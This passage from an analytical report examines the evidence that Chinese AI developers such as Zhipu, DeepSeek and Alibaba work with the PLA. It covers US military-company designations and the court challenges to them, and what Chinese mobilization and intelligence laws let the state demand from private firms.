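Tang is still both a Tsinghua professor and Zhipu's chief scientist, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (2026), which reports that students packed a 112-seat classroom for the first session of Tang's machine-learning course. Osawa, in *A Tsinghua Professor's Stealth LLM Startup Hits $1.4 Billion Valuation*, reports that another Tsinghua professor founded a model company in February 2026 and that its investors include Tencent.

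A professor who also works at a private lab can carry knowledge between the university and the lab without changing employers. If the PLA wanted advice from someone who understood frontier models, it could ask such a professor at a university that already works for it. That would be easier than recruiting an engineer from Zhipu and would not require control over the company. No public evidence shows that Tang has given the PLA such advice.

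In October 2026 Bloomberg reported that four of Zhipu's founders had worked on a research project partly funded by an institute that, according to Britain's MI5, has links to intelligence services (summarized in Seyfferth 2026, on the German site Dr. Web). This is stronger evidence than a degree because it concerns particular people, a particular project and its funding. It still does not establish a tie to the PLA, and helping to fund research does not by itself give an institute access to a company's unreleased models.

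### Joint laboratories and shared papers

Alibaba, the Zhejiang provincial government and Zhejiang University set up Zhejiang Lab, a state-backed laboratory in Hangzhou, in 2017. The lab describes its purpose as building "national strategic scientific and technological capabilities", and it also funds outside research and recruits graduates who trained abroad. Brazil calls it a nexus for sensitive technology research and treats its presence in Hangzhou as a sign that DeepSeek, which is also based there, is part of the national AI system. That link rests mostly on location, since Brazil does not identify a joint project between the two. Alibaba's researchers could share results with the state through the lab, but the lab's role in national strategy does not necessarily mean that it works for the PLA.

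Baidu's reported laboratory with China Electronics Technology Group, which worked on command and control, is a clearer military case.

Shared authorship should be the easiest of these connections to measure, since papers normally list each author's employer. The ChatBIT paper, for example, named the PLA academy where two of its authors worked. The studies of DeepSeek's authors do not count papers that its employees wrote with PLA researchers after joining the company. Such a count, extended to Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, would be more useful than a count of researchers' degrees from military-linked universities. It would miss secret work, but a steady run of joint papers would be strong evidence of a continuing connection.

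### Movement out of the labs

None of the talent studies described here reports that anyone left a frontier developer for a military institute, but none was designed to find such people. Allen's sample included researchers who had left DeepSeek, but Allen checked where they had studied, not where they went next.

The Hoover Institution found 31 people credited on all seven DeepSeek papers, the same number that had been credited on all of the first five, so the core group seems to have remained on the author lists. This is weak evidence that its members stayed at the company, because DeepSeek's papers also credit people who have left.

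When it is known where staff went after leaving a private lab, it tends to be another private company. Tech Buzz China Insider, a newsletter that maps the careers of researchers at 12 Chinese labs, reports that the developer 01.AI gave up competing at the frontier and its model and infrastructure teams moved to Alibaba. Pay probably helps keep people in the private sector. DeepSeek has allegedly offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million, which a military institute would struggle to match.

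Knowledge can also leave a company without anyone changing jobs. According to the Taipei Times, a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had provided technology services to PLA research institutions, but the official did not describe the services. According to IANS, the visitors to Zhipu's headquarters were associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force, which is thought to handle signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. If they spoke to Zhipu's engineers, even a few conversations could have helped the bureau, for example to adapt a model for hacking.

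Even a few recruits could help the PLA adapt published models. Training a new frontier model would be harder, because the recruits would also need thousands of advanced chips, a lot of data and colleagues with other skills.

An engineer who took a secret military job would probably stop publishing, and in a catalog of papers like OpenAlex would look much like someone who had retired. Such people are more likely to turn up in patents, because military institutes file many patents and each one names its inventors. Researchers could compare the names of former DeepSeek and Zhipu staff with the inventors on later PLA patents. Many Chinese researchers share a name, so each match would need to be confirmed by a second detail, such as a former co-author on the same patent.

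## What US military-company designations prove

American intelligence agencies may know about secret work that never appears in papers or patents. The US government has put several large Chinese AI companies on lists of businesses that it links to China's military or considers a security risk. The legal tests for these lists usually require much less than proof that a company helps the PLA, though many people read a listing as such proof. Judges have also found serious mistakes behind some of the listings.

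### Four lists with four tests

| List | Who decides | What officials must find | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1260H list | The Pentagon | A tie to certain Chinese state bodies, or status as a "military-civil fusion contributor" | No Pentagon contracts |
| Entity List | A committee of several departments, with Commerce publishing the result | Activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or a significant risk of them | Exports to the company need a license |
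| Military end-user list | The same committee | Support for military uses, or an unacceptable risk of diverting goods to them | Exports of certain goods need a license |
| Treasury's investment ban | The Treasury | Business in China's defense or surveillance-technology sector, or an ownership tie to a company in it | Americans may not trade the company's shares |

The military end-user test comes closest to requiring that a company actually help an army, but a risk that it will is enough to meet the test. The Entity List also covers conduct unrelated to the military. iFlytek, for example, is on it because of surveillance in Xinjiang. The Treasury applied its investment ban to the facial-recognition company SenseTime in 2021 for similar reasons.

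The Section 1260H list carries the most damaging label, "Chinese military company", but its immediate effects are fairly mild. Since June 30, 2026, the law has barred the Pentagon from buying from listed companies. From June 30, 2027, it will also bar the Pentagon from buying their products through contractors, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. The Departments of Homeland Security and Energy have their own restrictions. The list does not stop an American company from selling chips to Alibaba, or stop Airbnb from using Qwen. Being added to the Entity List hurts a developer more, because it can cut off access to American chips and software.

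Companies can also challenge a Section 1260H listing much more easily than an Entity List addition. They can take a 1260H listing to court under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to give reasons and evidence for their decisions. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from that kind of review, so the Commerce Department rarely has to defend an Entity List addition before a judge. The public therefore knows much more about how the Pentagon reaches its decisions than how the Commerce Department does.

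To defend a designation in court, the Pentagon needs only evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate, not proof that the company helps the PLA. Judges also defer heavily to the Pentagon on national security.

### How a company becomes a "fusion contributor"

Section 1260H lets the Pentagon list a company on either of two grounds. The first is that certain Chinese state bodies own or control the company, that it is "affiliated with" those bodies, or that it acts for them. The second is that it is a "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base". In both cases, the company must also do some kind of business and operate directly or indirectly in the United States.

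The second route sounds like a finding that a company helps to arm the PLA. But Congress defined the term with a list of criteria, and a company has to meet only one. The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), which contains the list published in June, gives the criterion for each company. They include:

- Knowingly receiving state help through programs tied to military planning, such as the "Little Giant" award for promising specialized firms or the "Single Champion" award for leading manufacturers
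- Affiliation with the PLA, the Ministry of State Security or one of three other state bodies
- A location in a military-civil fusion enterprise zone
- A license to produce military goods

Only the last of these comes close to showing that a company makes something for the armed forces. JA Solar, which makes solar panels, is on the list only because it has both awards.

The three other state bodies are the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which regulates the internet and telecommunications; the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which oversees the central government's companies; and SASTIND, which oversees defense research. MIIT and SASAC do a great deal of purely civilian work, but MIIT also runs the Seven Sons of National Defense, and SASAC owns the defense conglomerates. A company affiliated with either body can therefore be two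 steps away from the PLA.

Congress added affiliation to the first route in December 2024, along with more state bodies. It defined "affiliated with" as "in close formal or informal association". The Pentagon has gone further by listing many companies as "indirectly affiliated", meaning they are tied to something that is tied to one of the named bodies. In *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia questioned whether the law allows this. In the statute, the words "directly or indirectly" come before "owned" and "controlled" and most naturally apply only to them. The court didn't have to decide the point, because the Pentagon's evidence was too weak to win the case either way.

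A second open legal question is whether the Pentagon must show that a company really contributes to the defense industry, in addition to meeting one of the criteria. A trial judge held in 2025 that it must. In a later appeal by the drone maker DJI, both sides agreed with that reading, so Garcia (2026), in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, assumed it was right without deciding. If it is right, a contributor listing should mean somewhat more than an award or an affiliation.

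O'Keeffe (2026) writes in *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, three of China's biggest companies* that the Pentagon could theoretically justify designating almost any Chinese company with an American presence. That is slightly exaggerated, since a judge may ask how close the association is. But the criteria are so broad that a listing alone is little evidence of what a company does for the PLA.

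### The AI companies on the lists

| Company | US action | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Entity List, January 2025 | Advancing China's military modernization through AI research |
| Tencent | Section 1260H list, January 2025, kept in June 2026 | Indirect affiliation with the PLA |
| Alibaba | Section 1260H list, June 2026 | Indirect affiliation with SASAC; affiliation with MIIT |
| Baidu | Section 1260H list, June 2026 | The same two |
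| SenseTime | Section 1260H list, June 2026 | The same two |
| DeepSeek | Entity List addition approved in 2025 but not carried out by June 2026 | None published |

Zhipu faces the most direct accusation. When the Commerce Department added the company and its subsidiaries to the Entity List in January 2025, it claimed that they advanced China's military modernization by developing and integrating advanced AI research. If so, a frontier developer has itself helped the PLA. But the department named no contract, project or military unit, and research that Zhipu publishes openly could also advance military modernization in a loose sense. In November 2026, House committees described visits to Zhipu's headquarters by people linked to a PLA cyber unit. These visits make the accusation more plausible, but they don't show what officials knew when they listed the company.

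The Pentagon's only stated ground for listing Tencent is that the company is "indirectly affiliated with the PLA". The notice does not identify the intermediary. Tencent has been seeking removal from the list. If courts decide that the law does not cover indirect affiliation, the Pentagon will have to find another ground for the listing or show that the association is close enough to count as ordinary affiliation.

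The Pentagon announced the designations of Alibaba and Baidu on June 8, 2026, in an update to its list of Chinese military companies. The update added 65 entities, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). The list then had 188, according to the Associated Press' *Alibaba sues the U.S. for 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026). The published grounds for Alibaba, Baidu and SenseTime are identical and do not mention AI. The grounds for the carmaker NIO are nearly the same.

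The timing was partly political. The Pentagon had posted a very similar list in February but withdrew it within about an hour. O'Keeffe reports that a senior White House official had called to complain that it dropped two Chinese memory-chip makers. The June version restored them. Officials feared that removing the chipmakers would suggest they were no longer a threat and hurt the American chipmaker Micron. These concerns are normal in trade policy, but they have little to do with whether a company works for the PLA.

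Supporters of the list see it mainly as a warning. FDD's *Updated Pentagon List Targets China's Military-Civil Fusion Program* (2026) reports that John Moolenaar, chairman of the House China committee, described the designations as a warning to companies, officials and the public. This is a reasonable use for a list with such broad criteria. Chinese companies have become more careful about advertising military work, so a government that waited for proof might act too late. But a list broad enough to work well as a precaution will include many companies that have done nothing for the military.

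### The accusations against Alibaba

Alibaba sued the Pentagon on June 23, 2026, in a federal court in California, arguing that the designation had "no basis in fact or law". According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Alibaba Group Holding Limited v. United States Department of Defense*, Alibaba argues that the Pentagon broke the Administrative Procedure Act and denied the company due process, and that the designation is unconstitutionally vague. It also challenges a separate rule on lobbying. Alibaba denies any military ties and describes its products as tools for retail, logistics and business.

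In its two-sentence published explanation, the Pentagon does not identify the state company, joint project or shared investment that supposedly ties Alibaba to SASAC, or describe Alibaba's association with MIIT. MIIT regulates every large Chinese internet company, so the Pentagon will need to show that Alibaba's ties to the ministry go beyond ordinary dealings.

The best place to look for a link between Alibaba and the PLA is the administrative record, the file of evidence behind the company's designation, which the Pentagon produced in court on July 30. In WuXi's case, the equivalent file let a judge check a confident claim in the notice against its sources, and the claim failed that check. Alibaba's file may be stronger. Useful evidence would include a contract with a PLA unit, payments from one, or records of Alibaba engineers adapting a model for one.

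A much more serious accusation appeared outside the list. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba supported Chinese military operations against American targets. The memo reportedly alleged that the company gave the Chinese authorities and the PLA access to customer data, and that employees passed on knowledge of software flaws unknown to the software's makers. The Financial Times could not verify the allegations, and Alibaba denied them.

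If the memo is right, Alibaba has given the PLA direct help that nobody could get by downloading Qwen. But that help would mostly be data and hacking knowledge, which the PLA could have received without getting an unreleased model. The Pentagon mentioned none of this when it published its designation seven months later, but the omission is only weak evidence against the memo. Officials may have doubted the intelligence, wanted to protect its source, or preferred to cite an association with a ministry because that is easier to defend in court than a claim about a secret operation.

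The Pentagon's published grounds for designating Alibaba a "Chinese military company" concern the company's ties to two civilian bodies. The designation and the White House memo should therefore not be used to confirm each other, though someone who knows only the label might think the Pentagon had endorsed the memo's claims.

### The accusations against DeepSeek

In June 2025 a senior State Department official, speaking anonymously, told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. The official claimed this support went beyond access to the company's open-weight models. If so, DeepSeek has given the PLA more support than any public procurement record shows.

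The official gave little public evidence for the claim beyond saying that procurement records mentioned DeepSeek more than 150 times, as Haver had also found, and alleging that DeepSeek had provided technology services to PLA research institutions. Buyers wrote the procurement records, which do not show that DeepSeek supplied anything. "Services" could mean custom training by DeepSeek's engineers or an ordinary paid account that anyone can open online.

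The official also said that DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around American export controls on chips. This allegation may explain more of what happened next than the military claims do.

Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, recounts a Reuters report that in 2025 an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, along with the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. As of June 2026, the Trump administration had held off on adding them because it did not want to raise tensions with Beijing.

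The committee's approval suggests that officials from several departments thought the case against DeepSeek met the Entity List's test. But they could have approved it because of the chips alone, and nobody has published their reasons. The delay doesn't clear DeepSeek, since it came from diplomacy rather than a new look at the evidence.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu are not on the June 2026 Section 1260H list, but this too is poor evidence of independence. The Pentagon could now make an argument for listing DeepSeek much like those it has made about other companies. It lists the robot maker Unitree as "indirectly owned" by SASAC, and SASAC owns China Mobile and China Telecom, which invested in DeepSeek in the autumn. However, the trial judge in DJI's case thought that ownership under the law requires some control, and the investors in DeepSeek's second round have no votes. DeepSeek's American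 presence might also be disputed, although Americans can download its models and use its app.

### What judges found when they checked

| Company | Ruling | Result | Status afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi, phones | Trial court, March 2021 | The evidence was too weak | Removed from an earlier list |
| WuXi AppTec, drug research | Trial court, August 7, 2026 | All three grounds misread the evidence | Removed in November 2026 |
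| DJI, drones | Appeals court, August 14, 2026 | The lower court must reconsider one finding | Still listed |
| Hesai, sensors for cars | Appeals court, August 18, 2026 | The Pentagon gave no chance to respond | Still listed |
| Alibaba | Trial court, October 26, 2026 | Only the lobbying rule blocked | Still listed |

The Pentagon listed Xiaomi under an earlier law, at a time when a listing also triggered a ban on American investment. It based the designation largely on a state award to Xiaomi's founder and the company's investments in 5G and AI. A judge blocked the designation, and the Pentagon soon dropped it.

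The Pentagon then fared well in court for several years. In 2025 it won at trial against both Hesai and DJI. White & Case's *Court upholds Department of Defense designation of DJI* called challenges to such decisions "difficult but not futile". On June 11, 2026, WilmerHale wrote that the Pentagon had successfully defended its use of Section 1260H so far. Within ten weeks, the Pentagon had lost, at least in part, to WuXi, DJI and Hesai.

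#### WuXi and the 5.32% stake

WuXi's case is the most revealing because the judge compared the Pentagon's claims with its sources one by one. WuXi AppTec is a Chinese company that does research and manufacturing for drug makers. The Pentagon listed it as indirectly owned by SASAC and indirectly affiliated with SASTIND and the PLA.

The ownership claim was based on a fund belonging to AVIC, a state-owned aircraft maker. Pentagon analysts had mistaken the share of the fund's money invested in WuXi, 5.32%, for the share of WuXi that AVIC owned. By WuXi's calculation, a 5.32% stake in the company would have been worth about $850 million in 2019, more than 40 times the fund's total assets. The actual holding was worth about $200,000, or roughly 0.001% of the company.

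The supposed link to SASTIND came from five sets of drug studies at hospitals belonging to universities that SASTIND supervises. The Pentagon claimed that WuXi had received government approval for the studies and conducted them in partnership with the universities. Its source, a list of approvals from the science ministry, named other organizations as the applicants, mostly international drug companies, and listed WuXi only as an outside laboratory. The same list named the University of Michigan as the applicant for a study at a hospital affiliated with Peking University. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia observed that the Pentagon's logic would make Michigan a Chinese military company too.

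The link to the PLA was another entry on that list, for a study at the PLA's general hospital in Beijing. The applicant was the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk, and a WuXi subsidiary was one of three outside laboratories.

These mistakes concern a drug-research company, but the same method could easily lead to errors about AI companies. Peking University and Shanghai Jiao Tong are on the Pentagon's list of SASTIND-supervised universities, and many AI researchers have studied or worked at one of them. An analyst who treated every shared project with these universities as a partnership with the defense industry could link almost any Chinese AI developer to SASTIND.

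WuXi's victory was also limited. The judge issued a preliminary injunction, which applies only until the case is decided, and left the Pentagon free to list the company again with accurate evidence. In November the Pentagon removed WuXi to comply with the order (Yicai Global, *US DOD Removes WuXi AppTec From ‘Chinese Military Company’ List*, 2026). *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, presents the removal as proof that American security concerns lack a factual basis. But carelessness in one file does not show that the others are careless, and the official notice, which the article quotes, describes the removal as "without prejudice to relisting".

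#### DJI and the hidden explanation

DJI's appeal shows how little a successful designation can prove. The Pentagon had found that DJI received assistance through a program connected to military planning. The Pentagon's public evidence was a news article about DJI's recognition as a "National Enterprise Technology Center", a status that brings tax breaks and subsidies. According to the article, 1,636 organizations had this status. DJI claimed that Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell were among them.

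Garcia, writing for the appeals court, upheld the finding because the article reported that such centers enjoy many benefits, and it was reasonable to infer that DJI was receiving them. This is a fair reading of the law, and it means that a company can meet an important part of the test for a fusion contributor by accepting a tax break that more than a thousand others can get.

The Pentagon also had to explain how DJI contributes to the defense industry. It had written a section on this but blacked out everything except the heading. The trial judge upheld the designation anyway, using arguments from the Pentagon's lawyers and facts from other parts of the file. The appeals court ruled that judges cannot replace an agency's reasons with their own and sent the case back. The trial judge may now read the blacked-out section.

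Baptista and Chen (2026) report in *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* that the appeals court found merit in DJI's argument that the unclassified records did not support the Pentagon's conclusion. But the court did not decide whether DJI contributes to the defense industry, and the secret section may show that it does.

#### Hesai and the right to reply

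Hesai makes laser sensors that help cars detect their surroundings. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), the same appeals court ruled that the Pentagon should have shown the company its unclassified evidence and let it respond before making the decision final. The court sent the matter back to the Pentagon but left Hesai on the list. DJI had also complained about a lack of notice and lost. It had argued that the listing largely shut it out of its business, which was hard to believe because DJI is the world's leading drone maker. Hesai succeeded by arguing that the listing automatically excluded it from government contracts.

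This ruling could make later listings better evidence. WuXi had met Pentagon officials and answered their questions, but it did not see the Pentagon's file until it sued. If it had seen the file in advance, it could have pointed out the mistake about the fund in a one-page letter. When companies can correct such errors early, the Pentagon will be left with fewer bad grounds for its listings and some better ones. The Hesai ruling does not bind the California court hearing Alibaba's case, though the judge there may find it persuasive.

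#### Alibaba and the lobbying rule

The October ruling in Alibaba's case did not address the company's relationship with the PLA. Federal law bars the Pentagon from doing business with any company whose lobbyists also work for a listed company. According to Fortune (2026), lobbyists had to choose between listed Chinese companies and American defense contractors, and dropped the Chinese companies. Baptista and Chen report that Alibaba itself fired dozens of its Washington lobbyists after the designation.

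Judge Eumi Lee temporarily blocked the Pentagon from enforcing this rule against companies that do business with Alibaba's lobbyists. The court will decide separately whether Alibaba should come off the list, according to Dow Jones' *Alibaba Scores U.S. Legal Win in Pentagon Lobbying Ban Challenge* (2026). A Morningstar analyst called the order "a symbolic and procedural win". Two subsidiaries of the carmaker BYD sued over the same rule in September. Neither the listing nor the headlines about Alibaba's victory are good evidence of whether it has military ties.

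### Known PLA suppliers that are not on the list

Section 1260H listings can be checked against companies whose sales to the PLA are public. CSET's researchers described four prominent private vendors: iFlytek Digital, PIESAT, Chengdu JOUAV and Sichuan Tengden. Only JOUAV is on the June 2026 list. The Department of Defense describes it as directly affiliated with the PLA, which fits its record of drone sales. Tengden is not listed, although it sold the PLA Rocket Force a combat drone, a far clearer case of military help than anything in the published grounds for listing Alibaba. 100 Trust, the DeepSeek integrator that the PLA later banned, is not listed either.

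This is largely because the law limits the list to companies that operate directly or indirectly in the United States, and Tengden and 100 Trust may have no business there. A company's chance of being listed therefore depends heavily on its size and American presence. Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York and which has customers around the world, is a more likely target than a Taiyuan IT company that works for the PLA every month.

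The comparison covers only a handful of companies, and the published list may be incomplete because the Pentagon also sends Congress a classified version. But the comparison suggests that the list is a poor guide to which companies help the PLA. A better test would take all 243 private vendors in CSET's data, keep those with some American business, and compare their listing rate with that of similar companies with no known PLA contracts. If the two rates were close, a listing would be almost no evidence of military sales.

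The wording of a company's entry is more informative than the fact that the company is listed. A direct affiliation with the PLA or a military production license deserves more weight than an indirect affiliation with SASAC. Of the entries for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and SenseTime, only Tencent's mentions the PLA, and it gives no details.

### What secret evidence might add

The published grounds for a designation, such as the two sentences on Alibaba, may not be all the government knows. Officials need only one ground that holds up in court, and they have good reason to leave out intelligence that could expose a source. Since 2024 the law has expressly allowed the Pentagon to show classified evidence to a judge without showing it to the company.

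The secret evidence may also be weak. In WuXi's case, the Pentagon told the court that each of its three grounds was enough by itself, and all three came from misreading public documents. If officials had strong secret evidence against WuXi, they had every reason to use it. But this is one case about a biotech company, so we can infer little from it about what intelligence agencies know about DeepSeek or Alibaba, which interest them much more.

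DJI's case may provide the first useful test. If the trial judge reads the blacked-out section and upholds the finding, outsiders will know that an independent reader accepted at least one secret explanation. Even then, "contributes to the defense industrial base" could mean selling ordinary drones that soldiers happen to use. For a frontier developer, the important question would still be whether the evidence showed its own engineers, custom training or unreleased models reaching the PLA. No published designation of an AI company has shown this. Only the accusations against Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek suggest it, and they come with almost no public evidence.

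### How state ownership would change a company's position

The lists also bear on the claim that nationalization would bring sanctions. The Pentagon can list a company that SASAC owns without relying on awards or affiliations. Its entire published case against China Telecom is that SASAC directly owns and controls the company. If SASAC took over a developer that operated in the United States, the developer would automatically qualify for listing and would have few grounds to challenge it in court.

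Private ownership does not prevent a company from being designated, but it gives the company a chance to challenge the designation, as Xiaomi and WuXi did successfully. Alibaba is already on the Section 1260H list, so a takeover would add no new penalty under that section, though it would make Alibaba lose a lawsuit it might otherwise win. Zhipu already needs US permission to import American technology. Moonshot, which is not on the list and is trying to sell shares to investors, would probably have more to lose.

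## What Chinese law lets the military demand from a private firm

In peacetime, none of the four relevant Chinese laws clearly obliges private companies to give the military whatever technology it asks for, though American officials often claim that companies have this duty. Two of the laws do impose vague duties to help, and the state's powers grow a great deal once it orders a mobilization.

| Law | Who can make demands | What they can demand | When | Compensation | Penalty for refusing |
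|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilization Law (2010, revised 2026) | Local governments, at the military's request | Equipment, premises, goods and people's service | After a mobilization decision or in an emergency | Direct losses | Compulsion and possible fines, in the April 2026 draft |
| National Defense Law (revised 2020) | The state, through local governments | Equipment, vehicles, premises and other property | When mobilization requires it | Direct losses | Left to other laws |
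| National Intelligence Law (2017) | State security, police and military intelligence | "Necessary" support for intelligence work | At any time | Losses | Up to 15 days' detention for obstruction |
| Data Security Law (2021) | Police and state security | Data | At any time, for national security or criminal cases | None stated | Fines of up to 500,000 yuan for a company |

Legislators made small changes to the Intelligence Law in 2018. They revised the Mobilization Law much more thoroughly in August 2026, and the new version took effect on October 1.

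### After a mobilization decision

The new text of the National Defense Mobilization Law, which takes effect on October 1, 2026, appears in 党建网's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026). The law allows mobilization without a war. The Standing Committee of China's legislature decides on a national or partial mobilization, and the president then issues the order. If a direct threat requires an immediate response, the cabinet and the Central Military Commission can act without waiting for the Standing Committee's decision, reporting to it as they do so.

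The Institute for the Study of War's *China Taiwan Update September 4 2026* (2026) argues that the revised National Defense Mobilization Law probably lets Beijing use the law in more situations short of war, because it now covers threats to China's "development interests". The phrase is vague enough to include a blockade or perhaps severe sanctions. The change is smaller than it looks, though, because the National Defense Law has covered development interests since 2020, and the translation in Lexis China's *National Defense Mobilization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2010) shows that the 2010 law already included the emergency route.

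Under the April 2026 draft, as reproduced by NPC Observer, a military unit that needs civilian resources submits a requisition request, and a government at county level or above then takes them, registers them and gives the owner a receipt. The PLA can't collect them from a company itself. According to the Yangtse Evening Post's *国防动员人人有责* (2026), the final law still requires the government to return what it took and pay fair compensation for direct losses.

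The final version also added expropriation, which was not in the April draft. In Chinese law, requisition usually means temporary use and expropriation means taking ownership. The National Defense Law already provided for compensation after "expropriation or requisition", according to the translation in China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020), although Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* presents expropriation as a new power over private property. After a mobilization, the state could therefore take ownership of a developer's data center. Taking the company itself would be a bigger step, since neither law mentions shares.

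A clause on special measures comes closer to formal nationalization. The April draft allowed the government, during a mobilization, to impose undefined "control" on whole industries, including telecommunications and information networks. Russia used a similar power without buying the companies involved when it put the local businesses of Danone and Carlsberg under "temporary management" in 2023, as Kwiatkowski recounts in *China's New Mobilisation Law Learns From Russia*.

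Under the draft, a company that refused a demand would first get a deadline. The government could then force it to comply and fine it, though the draft did not say how much. China's Criminal Law sets much harsher penalties in wartime. In serious cases, managers can go to prison for up to five years for refusing a military order for goods, or longer if the consequences are grave. Refusing a requisition is punishable by up to three years.

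### What companies owe in peacetime

In peacetime, the Mobilization Law requires companies to help prepare for mobilization, mostly by providing information. The government surveys the resources it could use in a war, and the revision adds a legal duty for surveyed companies to answer truthfully, completely and on time. Statistics offices and ministries collect the answers and pass them to the mobilization office, which can gather the information directly only after a mobilization begins. A developer might have to report how many chips and engineers it has, but reporting that it has a model would not require handing the model over.

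Another new article directs the state to collect and use data closely related to mobilization "in accordance with law". Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026) concludes that this removes any meaningful legal barrier between a Chinese company's data and the PLA. Datenna, which sells risk screening to investors, overstates the article's effect. The article does not specify which agency can demand which data, and "in accordance with law" suggests that officials need authority from another legal provision.

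Companies with military production or repair tasks must also keep the necessary technology, data and software in reserve, maintain specialist teams and hold regular drills. The law is unclear about how a company gets such a task and whether it can refuse. The next article relies on market mechanisms and directs the state to "encourage and support" participation, which suggests that companies mostly volunteer.

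Officials could also place demands on an AI developer through the catalogue of important products, which the cabinet and the Central Military Commission approve. Products in the catalogue must meet defense requirements from the design stage onward. If officials added large language models, the military would have a say in how developers build them but still no right to a copy.

Hoffman, in *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*, reads the draft more broadly, arguing that it makes AI developers directly accountable to wartime planning and treats a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3 as a "mobilizable asset". This is a reasonable description of what Beijing wants but a doubtful reading of the text, because the duties to stockpile and supply software apply to companies that have military tasks or supply those that do. Kimi K3 is also a poor example, since the PLA can download it.

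### Model weights, computers and engineers

A developer's computers are the easiest of its assets to requisition. The April draft defined civilian resources as facilities, equipment, premises and other goods that organizations or individuals own or use, so the state could take over servers that a developer only rents. The draft left requisition for military exercises to separate rules, and those rules might give the PLA some access to computing power without a mobilization.

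Model weights are harder to fit into that definition because they are files. Elsewhere, the law lists technology, data and software separately from equipment and materials, so legislators could have named software in the definition if they had wanted officials to requisition it. An official could answer that the disks holding the weights are equipment, or rely on the phrase "other property" in the National Defense Law. I expect the official would win that argument in a war, but the wording leaves room for dispute.

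The rules on return and compensation also don't work well for a model. A government can return the disks and keep a copy of the weights. Because the developer still has its own copy, it might have no direct loss to claim, even if the leak of an unreleased model ruined its business.

The state can call on engineers for "defense service", which includes supporting military operations, but it can't requisition them. The draft covered men aged 18 to 60, women aged 18 to 55, and older people with special skills. Employers would keep paying those called up. Both the draft and the final law require companies in listed industries, including telecommunications and cybersecurity, to provide such service. AI is not on the list, though officials could argue that Alibaba's cloud business belongs to one of those two industries.

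During a mobilization, ministries can also arrange for other companies to send technology and staff to military producers. This is the closest the law comes to ordering DeepSeek's engineers to adapt a model for the PLA.

### The dispute over Article 7

The Intelligence Law matters most in peacetime because its powers don't depend on mobilization. Article 7 requires all organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret what they learn about it.

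Murray Scot Tanner, in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law: From Defense to Offense* (2017), reads the National Intelligence Law as creating an affirmative duty to help the intelligence services. American officials usually read it more broadly, and the text gives them some support. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies, including military intelligence, ask organizations for necessary assistance. Their officers can also examine and take relevant files and items if they have approval and show identification. Because of the law's secrecy rule, outsiders would probably never hear about a request.

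Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law at Yale, argues for a narrower reading in *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why it Doesn't Matter* (2024). Several details of the law support this reading. Article 7 covers only intelligence work, so a PLA logistics unit could not use it to get a model for planning truck routes. Article 8 requires intelligence agencies to respect the lawful rights of organizations. The power to requisition covers vehicles, communications devices and buildings, but not technology in general. The penalty is for obstructing intelligence officers, which may not include declining to help them.

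The narrower reading fits the text better, but it is much less reassuring as a prediction. Responding in 2019 to a legal opinion that defended Huawei, Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, argued that whatever the statutes require, a Chinese company has no practical way to resist a government determined to get its help. Chinese courts are not independent of the Party, and they do not accept lawsuits over acts of state in national defense. Alibaba could challenge the Pentagon's label before an American judge, but it could not count on a Chinese court to hear a similar case against the PLA.

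The two sides are therefore partly answering different questions. Article 7 does not make every Chinese engineer an agent of the PLA, but a company that refused a serious request could still expect trouble. Ford's claim that diverting technology to the military is "easy and routine" needs evidence from practice, which can't be found in the text of Article 7.

### Mobilization offices and company militias

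Most evidence of mobilization in practice concerns preparation. In November 2026 the mobilization office in Nanjing's Gulou district began a lecture tour on the new law, and the first audience included company heads and militia commanders. Recorded Future's *Inside China's National Defense Mobilization Reform* (2022) uses a draft Central Military Commission document to describe the surveys of civilian resources and the growth of "new-type" militias. Thorne's testimony to a US commission, *China's National Defense Mobilization System* (2024), describes mobilization as a way to match economic development with what the state expects to need in an emergency.

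Some militias are based in companies. The Financial Times reported in 2011 that young employees of Nanhao, a technology company in Hebei province, belonged to a cyber militia with separate groups for attack and defense. More recently, companies with no obvious military role have opened "people's armed forces departments", which organize militia training and recruitment. The dairy company Yili did so in 2023.

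A militia unit at an AI developer would give the local military command regular contact with the company's engineers. The command could train them in peacetime and call them up in a mobilization. But joining a militia doesn't give an engineer the right to hand over the employer's model. There is also no well-known example of a militia at DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu.

The system may also work badly. Domino Theory reports that researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology expected China's drone industry to meet only 60% of wartime needs, mostly because civilian companies are hard to mobilize. China makes about 70% of the world's drones, so a shortage of factories is evidently not the problem. Mobilizing AI companies might be easier, since a few developers hold the best models.

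### An unwilling developer

Suppose a PLA command wants a model that a private developer has finished but not released. The founder refuses for fear of losing customers and staff. China is at peace and nobody has ordered a mobilization.

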